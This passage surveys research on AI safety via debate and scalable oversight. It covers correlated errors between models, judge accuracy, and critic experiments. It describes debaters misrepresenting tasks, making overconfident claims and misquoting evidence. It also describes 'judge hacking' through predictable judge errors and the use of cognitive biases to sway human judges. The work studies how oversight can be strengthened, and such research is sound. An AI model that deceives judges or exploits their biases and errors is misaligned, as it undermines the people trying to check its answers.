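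Language models often don't ask each other for information they lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models in group discussions where each member had facts the others lacked. In one task, four AI systems must choose a place to shelter from a disaster. All of them know that a bridge leads to one town, that a tunnel leads to another, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together show that a burning truck blocks the tunnel. The right choice is the hill, which also has a driveway, but none of the systems can work this out alone.

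Across 65 such tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single AI that had all the facts. The groups could use the facts but did not volunteer them. On a sample of 18 tasks, making every member reveal everything at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. A lighter rule, under which each member gave one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, raised it to 80%. Larger groups generally did worse, whereas in Young's model adding a debater never does harm. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

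Telling one member of a group of four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. None of these groups had a judge or a reward for winning, so the results measure how well models pool facts by default, not how well they would after being trained to debate.

Developers can also make copies of one model know different things by giving them different documents. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast the answers to 250 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. All three copies read the same half of the documents on each question, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The copies then exchanged arguments, along with any documents they cited. The researchers measured the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared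 difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

The copies scored 0.165 with divided documents and 0.182 in an ordinary discussion where they all read everything (lower is better). Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.178. But the ordinary discussion also let the copies see one another's probabilities. When copies with identical documents exchanged only arguments, they also scored 0.165. On a second set of questions, dividing the documents still helped, with a score of 0.221 compared with 0.243. Private evidence is therefore useful, but some of the apparent benefit came from preventing the copies from following one another's probabilities.

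### Why identical debaters can still help a judge

If two models know exactly the same things, *p* is 0 and Young's formula gives no gain from debate. Young concludes that self-play eliminates debate's advantage.

This follows only because Young assumes the judge scores every answer perfectly. A single model then gains nothing by lying, and a second model has no lies to refute. But a judge who can't score answers reliably may believe a model that says a medicine is safe when it knows the medicine is dangerous. A copy of the model that gains by exposing the lie can point out the danger, even though both copies know the same things.

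Michael and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for this, because debate beat consultancy even though both debaters had access to the same text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when a model was trained to debate copies of itself. Young's result therefore limits what identical debaters can discover together, but it doesn't cover how well they can keep each other honest. Copies may still fail to correct mistakes they share.

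Shared knowledge even has an advantage when debaters may lie. If only one debater has read a trial report, it can misquote the report and the other can't tell. Giving both debaters the report makes the lie easier to refute, but leaves them with no private knowledge. A debater can avoid this conflict by handing over the documents behind its claims, as the copies in the forecasting experiment did. The opponent can then check evidence it didn't have at the start.

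### Resolving disagreements instead of debating them

Some researchers conclude that AI systems with different knowledge should collaborate rather than compete. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to find errors in GPT-4's answers. A judge that always sided with whichever model was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Competitive debate achieved none of this reduction, and for four of the six pairs it scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model on a 100-point measure that emphasises catching every error. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

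The researchers then told the models to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, and this did better on average than the stronger model alone. They also prove that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but the proof compares the best equilibrium of collaboration with the worst equilibrium of competition. It also assumes that collaborating models aim to inform the judge, whereas the experiments relied on prompts to make them do so.

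Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a procedure modelled on human mediation. Two AI systems give different answers to a question. In each round, each system reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then judges.

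The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two systems disagreed and one of them was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two AI systems, with no discussion | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but not quite as well as a judge who knew which system was stronger and always followed it.

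To check whether the weaker system was simply deferring to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on questions chosen so that each system was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations of systems, judge and question set, while debate averaged about 42%. Always following one system would have scored about 50%, so the discussion in disagreement resolution helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

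Disagreement resolution had the greatest advantage over debate with weak judges. Stronger judges did about three to four percentage points better with debate. This makes sense because disagreement resolution leaves the judge little to do. The judge GPT-4o mini accepted the answer the two systems had agreed on in 605 of 607 cases. If the systems agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never notices. On the hardest question set, judges chose the right answer only about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved their disagreement, compared with about 57% when the judges read the two systems' independent arguments.

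Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest system would undermine both debate and disagreement resolution. But only debate gives the other system a reason to expose the dishonest one.

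## Debaters that make the same mistakes

Opposed incentives don't help if neither debater notices the error. If two copies of a model misread a unit of dosage, as in an earlier example, neither will notice a dangerous dose, however large the reward for winning. How often this happens depends on how many mistakes each debater makes and how many of those mistakes they share.

### How often both debaters miss a flaw

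Suppose each of two debaters misses the flaw in 20% of false claims. Both then miss it in 4% if their errors are unrelated, as calculated earlier, and in 20% if they always miss the same flaws. In general, if each debater misses a share *p* of flaws and their error correlation is *r*, then

share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they coincide.

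| Error correlation | Both miss the flaw | Share of one debater's misses that the other catches | Confidence in a claim that neither disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 83% |

The last column is for a judge who starts at 50% and knows that the debaters dispute a claim only when they have found a flaw. When the debaters' errors coincide, the second debater adds nothing, because the judge's confidence would also rise to 83% if a single debater raised no objection.

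Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of the formula in which the two error rates can differ:

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

An opponent whose errors are less correlated with a debater's may also make more errors. Suppose a developer needs an opponent for a debater that misses 20% of flaws. One candidate also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.3, so both debaters would miss 8.8% of flaws. Another candidate misses 40%, with a correlation of only 0.1, so both would miss 10%, which makes the first candidate the better choice even though its errors are more correlated with the debater's.

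The error correlations in the studies below come from models answering questions. A debater that has to find a flaw to win may search harder than those models did, so the correlations may overstate how often trained debaters would miss the same flaw.

### How many independent voices a group contains

Adding debaters helps less when their errors are correlated. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, treat each answer as a noisy estimate of the truth and calculate how much noise remains in the average. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of *r*, then *n* of them are worth

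*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Five debaters with a correlation of 0.9 count as 5 / 4.6, or about 1.1. However many debaters there are, the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.11 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.67 at 0.6.

This formula applies to averages and, roughly, to votes. A debate needs only one debater to find the flaw, but extra debaters may still add little. Suppose each debater misses 20% of flaws. On 60% of questions, the debaters either all find the flaw or all miss it, and on the rest their errors are unrelated. The errors of any two debaters then have a correlation of 0.6, and both debaters miss the flaw 13.6% of the time. With five debaters, all five would still miss it 12% of the time.

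### Measuring whether models err alike

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

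Two debaters who each miss 20% of flaws, and both miss 13.6%, are both right or both wrong on 87.2% of flaws. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 68%. Their error consistency is the increase over chance divided by the largest possible increase, which is 0.192 / 0.32, or 0.6, the same as their error correlation.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more detailed measure for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. If the questions in the example had four options and the two models always made the same mistake when both were wrong, their CAPA score would be 0.63. If they instead chose at random among the three wrong options, it would be 0.37. CAPA also accounts for confidence, so a model that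 gives two options 51% and 49% barely disagrees with one that gives them 49% and 51%, although their top answers differ.

CAPA's correction for chance assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumption makes CAPA scores too high. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even unrelated models will often choose it.

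### Abler models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group, so that similarity between versions of the same model could not produce the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

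Two stronger debaters may both miss fewer flaws even if their mistakes are more correlated, because each misses fewer on its own. Suppose two weak models each miss 40% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.2, and two strong models each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6. Both weak models miss the same flaw 20.8% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the strong models. But a weak model catches 48% of the flaws its partner misses, while a strong one catches 36%. If models improved in this way, debate would correct a smaller share of the errors they still made.

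*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

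*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) suggests that models are still becoming more alike. Its agreement score was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But most of the 2026 models were closed and none of the 2024 models was at the frontier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from the effects of these differences. The study measured agreement in general, not shared errors.

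A judge can share the debaters' mistakes too. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). If a debater and an AI judge share a misconception, the judge may reject a correct objection from an opponent who doesn't share it. The same problem affects panels of AI judges.

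### What discussion does to errors

Most experiments on diversity use cooperative discussion, in which no model gains by finding a flaw in another's answer. These experiments can show whether a group produces different answers and whether its members use them, but not whether rivals would expose each other's errors.

In Choi and colleagues' model, described earlier, each copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning it may rise or fall but stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Discussion therefore can't improve expected accuracy in this model, but better starting answers can.

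In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried starting the discussion from more diverse answers. They drew ten answers from a model and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The method can also put the right answer in the minority. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different. A random five would contain 3.5 right answers on average, but the most diverse five would contain only two. If only one of the ten is right, however, the most diverse five are more likely than a random five to include it. The method should therefore help most on hard questions, where wrong answers are common.

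On a test of common sense, Qwen's accuracy was 83.6% with a diverse start and 80.8% with a majority vote. But on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a diverse start did worse than a majority vote for both Qwen (74.3% versus 76.4%) and Llama. Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to state their confidence accurately and to use one another's confidence when revising. They prove that if confident answers are right more often, giving them more weight raises the expected belief in the right answer. With both changes, Qwen scored 76.9% on MMLU, slightly above the majority vote.

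Nguyen and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement during the discussion. After each round, another model passed on only the answers that differed most from one another and from the majority. Average accuracy over six tests was 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with a majority vote, depending on the model.

Without such measures, discussion tends to make errors more correlated. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model discuss questions for up to twelve rounds. As a control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. On questions where the copies disagreed at the start, the three counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voices after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. By the formula above, these figures correspond to correlations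 of at least 0.9 after discussion and about 0.2 to 0.4 after reconsidering alone.

After three rounds, discussion was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers for two of the three models tested, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than when they reconsidered alone. Many changes of answer also seem to have preceded the reasoning meant to justify them. When a copy of Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading the others, the researchers could obtain the new answer before it had written any reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone.

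Debaters who gain only by winning have no such reason to converge. But if they can change their answers during the debate, the judge should give more weight to agreement from before they read each other's arguments.

### When mixed teams help

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams of ten copies of the same model. On hard arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% after discussion and 48.3% when the copies corrected their own work separately. At least one copy had the right answer after discussion in 53% of cases, but the copies usually voted for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after discussion and 63.2% when the copies instead read reasoning about unrelated problems. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as separate self-correction.

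Mixed teams have more chances to correct their members' errors, and they correct more of them. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models from 11 developers. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. In 19 combinations of team and task, a mixed team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten percentage points.

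This gain did not require discussion. Across 80 mixed teams of three, accuracy averaged 88.4% after three rounds of discussion and 89.4% when the researchers instead took a vote on nine separate answers from the same members. A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found more benefit in discussion. The models worked on puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. On puzzles with four characters, the team's accuracy rose from 17.3% before discussion to 69.3% after it. Some of the gain may have come from extra chances to reason, or from a supervising model, such as GPT-5, that broke ties. A mixed team of strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, but the two teams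 contained different models, so diversity may not be the reason.

Wu and colleagues also found that weak models gave in to wrong majorities. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer in as few as 3.6% of cases, compared with 34.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such corrections were rare, but they contributed more to accuracy than any other change of position.

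A mixed team can also do worse than its best member. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Unequal ability can cause such a gap between the vote and the best model even when errors are unrelated. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. Unequal ability is a less likely explanation with 15 models, because 15 models with unrelated errors that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

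### What makes debaters err differently

Varying how randomly a model chooses its words has little effect on the accuracy of a vote among its answers. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among answers produced at one setting with votes among answers from a range of settings, and average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point.

Giving the debaters different prompts helps only slightly. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the field. The error correlation between the advocate and the expert was 0.86, while the sceptic's was 0.52 with the advocate and 0.65 with the expert. With these correlations, the three roles counted as about 1.3 independent voices. The sceptic was more independent on some tasks, and its correlation with the advocate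 was 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims. Rewriting the prompts did not remove the shared errors, as 49 of 120 test items were still judged wrongly under all eight versions.

Personas can also make the models less accurate. When Ferreira and colleagues gave a team three nearly identical personas, its accuracy on a test of common sense was 7.3 percentage points lower than with no personas. With the most varied personas, it was about four points lower.

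Using different model families, such as Llama and Qwen, slightly reduces error correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. By the formula above, five debaters would be equivalent to 2.0 independent debaters if they came from the same family and 2.5 if they came from different families.

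Whether two models came from the same family had almost no effect on how often both accepted a false claim. With one type of probe, the rate was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With another, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure how often two particular models fail together than to rely on their being from different families. These figures come from probes, and the results may differ for the models' written answers.

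To measure shared failures directly, a developer needs questions with known answers. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model separately about two claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and the developer can tell this without knowing which claim is true. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, the test misses their shared error because each model's answers are consistent. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, the researchers found that the test detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their written answers.

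Whether debaters make the same mistakes may depend more on how they were produced than on their family names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* found that the more differently models were produced, the less likely they were to fail together. Different training data should also help, since a mistake in one collection of texts may be missing from another. But models from different developers could still share misconceptions if they were trained on much the same public text or on one another's outputs.

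Giving debaters different evidence and tools probably helps most against shared mistakes. A document can supply a fact that neither model learned in training, and a calculator doesn't make a language model's arithmetic errors. The forecasting experiment in the last section gives this some support, though private documents accounted for only part of the gain. Ji also recommends different evidence or different models, but tested neither. Evidence can't correct every shared error, because two copies of a model that both misread a unit of dosage will misread it in any document.

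Evidence and tools are therefore the most promising sources of diversity, followed by training data and methods, then model family, then prompts, and then randomness. This order is a judgement based on separate experiments, since none of these studies compared all five on the same questions.

### Debates between different models

Few experiments have had models from different families debate before a judge. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini debated three models from Mistral. Six of seven AI judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, with Mistral Large first and GPT-4o Mini second. The experiment was designed to find the best debater, so the results don't show whether a rival from another family exposes more of a debater's errors than a copy of that debater would.

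Jiang and colleagues' main test also included debates between different models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but only on questions where the two disagreed, so it left out questions on which both made the same mistake. To measure how much diversity of errors helps a judge, researchers would need to include those questions and compare equally accurate pairs of debaters that differ in how often both get the same question wrong.

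## What judges do in experiments

A debater that finds its opponent's error still has to convince the judge. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often judges reach the right answer after a debate and compared this with their accuracy after consultancy, before the debate, or both. In most recent experiments, the debaters are two copies of one model that have been prompted to argue but not trained to win.

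### From hidden texts to visible problems

The first studies used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them (described in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in those consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems also helped judges who could not see the text, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

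When the judge can't see the text, debate can easily help because one side can quote a sentence that the other left out. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of it probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one.

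Jiang and colleagues argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability. A patient who can't interpret a scan needs a different kind of help from one who just hasn't seen it. People who supervise very capable AI systems will often have the evidence but be unable to interpret it.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested what an opponent adds when the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, writes a program or solves a puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the answer is right and explains why. After another turn from each, a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The study compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

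The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. They could check every answer automatically. In all five pairings, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems on its own. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post about the work, adds three pairings on mathematics.

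They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it would identify no wrong answers. In this table, "answer alone" means the judge saw no speeches, and "one critique" means it saw the answer and the critic's first speech.

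| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
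| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the original five pairings, and in five of all eight. It beat showing the judge only the answer in only four pairings, by a wide margin in the same three original ones and slightly in one of the mathematics ones. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate only undid the harm that the proposer's speeches had done.

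A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 tends to be higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided. This could overstate debate's advantage, since judges approve too often under consultancy. The researchers then published plain accuracy, which was higher under debate than under consultancy by 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points on the two logic pairings and by 7.6 on the large Qwen pairing for code. On mathematics, the gains in the two successful pairings were 2.5 and 5.0 points. Debate therefore did improve accuracy, but often by less than macro-F1 suggests. For code, a simpler prompt improved consultancy's results and reduced debate's lead in macro-F1 from 14.0 points to 7.3.

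### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

Debate can fail even when the critic is better at checking answers than at producing them. In all five original pairings, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly assess 76% to 91% of answers. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the judge was already about as good as the critic at assessing answers, so it had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

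The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who gave correct verdicts had checked anything themselves. In the three successful pairings, they had done so in 91% to 100% of debates. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, this judge tended to summarise the two sides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points and a given total *s*, where each point adds the number of points in the branch that starts from it, including itself. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum and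 suggested trying three points with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program.

In the second case, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero. The program contained no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

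Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The update also casts some doubt on the second condition. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But the researchers suspect that judges often just adopt the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check it.

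Most of the benefit came from the critic's first speech. In the three successful pairings of the original study, judges who saw only that speech gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second independent consultant did not have the same effect on the code problems, because the second consultant argued for an answer but did not check the first consultant's argument. For labelling answers, a developer could get nearly all of debate's benefit from one critique, at lower cost. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, but the study did not test this.

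The critic in this study was free to agree with the proposer, unlike the opponent in a zero-sum debate. The same commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, said the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. The study shows how much an honest second opinion helps the judge, but it provides little evidence about a critic that gains by misleading the judge.

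### How weak a judge can be

A judge who is too weak can't check even a good objection. Carro and colleagues note that in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

The difficulty of the question also matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini judged debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and in each debate one of the two was right. The judge chose the right answer 69.2% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.6% of the time on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, which is worse than picking a debater at random.

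In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the outcome of a debate depends on the models' ability. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win ten times for every loss. Each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings as a debater and as a judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The researchers had expected the second result because the two debaters pull the judge in opposite directions. They found a similar pattern on two other question sets, but on a fourth the judge's ability made little difference.

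They then estimated the chance of successfully supervising a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimate for debate was 51.7%, and it falls as the gap widens. This is not much reassurance, because a judge who guessed between two sides would succeed half the time in a single stage. The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other.

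The theoretical protocols require debaters to split their claims into smaller ones, but debaters in these experiments mostly argue in ordinary prose without doing so. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this looser form of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### People and AI models as judges of the same topics

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with no strong opinion. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate could correct people who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably believe the false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather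 than an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. They spoke at the same time in each round, and the researchers swapped the order in which the judge read their arguments. Each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then answered again. About half the participants began with the wrong general belief about the topic. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

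Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate experiment, or from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92. An increase this large is unlikely to occur by chance. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, which makes the difference in gains look somewhat larger than the difference in final accuracy, which was about nine points.

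If a judge's verdicts are right 57.6% of the time, someone who was 50% sure of an answer should be only 57.6% sure after the judge picks it. The judges' confidence helps identify the more accurate verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after debate. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident.

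Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Participants judged it correctly 58.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 50.6% before. The difference suggests that people learned something about the topic and did not merely pick the better speaker, but it could easily be due to chance.

AI judges gave mixed results. This table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not first instil a belief in them.

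| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. After debate, all these judges except Gemma were still much more accurate than people. Their training probably covered most of the facts, so the debate could give them little new information but could still lead them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

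The researchers also told AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. This reduced their initial accuracy to roughly 50%, and debate then raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2, debate lowered the misinformed judges' accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the judges both to keep to the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

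Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This would explain why people gained more than AI models, and why the early experiments with hidden texts were so successful. No outside experts had checked the statements in this study. Each statement also depended on a single fact, so debates over long chains of reasoning may go differently.

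### Errors that a debater can predict

Repeating a debate can average out a judge's random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are worse because a debater can learn to rely on them, as Alice could on the misread handwriting in the invoice dispute. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this judge hacking and, according to Carro and colleagues, show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and that what matters is the judge's performance on the worst claim a debater can steer towards, not on the average claim.

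In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far presentation can sway human judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and could not invent any. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases: a preference for longer arguments, a preference for technical language, a tendency to overlook fallacies, and anchoring, or giving too much weight to what one hears first. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

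Rewriting a side's speeches raised its chance of winning by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Rewriting helped a side whether or not it was telling the truth. Estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each had too few participants for a firm conclusion. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average rewritten speech would probably have had less effect. A debater rewarded for winning would also select speeches that sway judges. The researchers did not test debates in which both sides used the same style, where the effects might cancel out.

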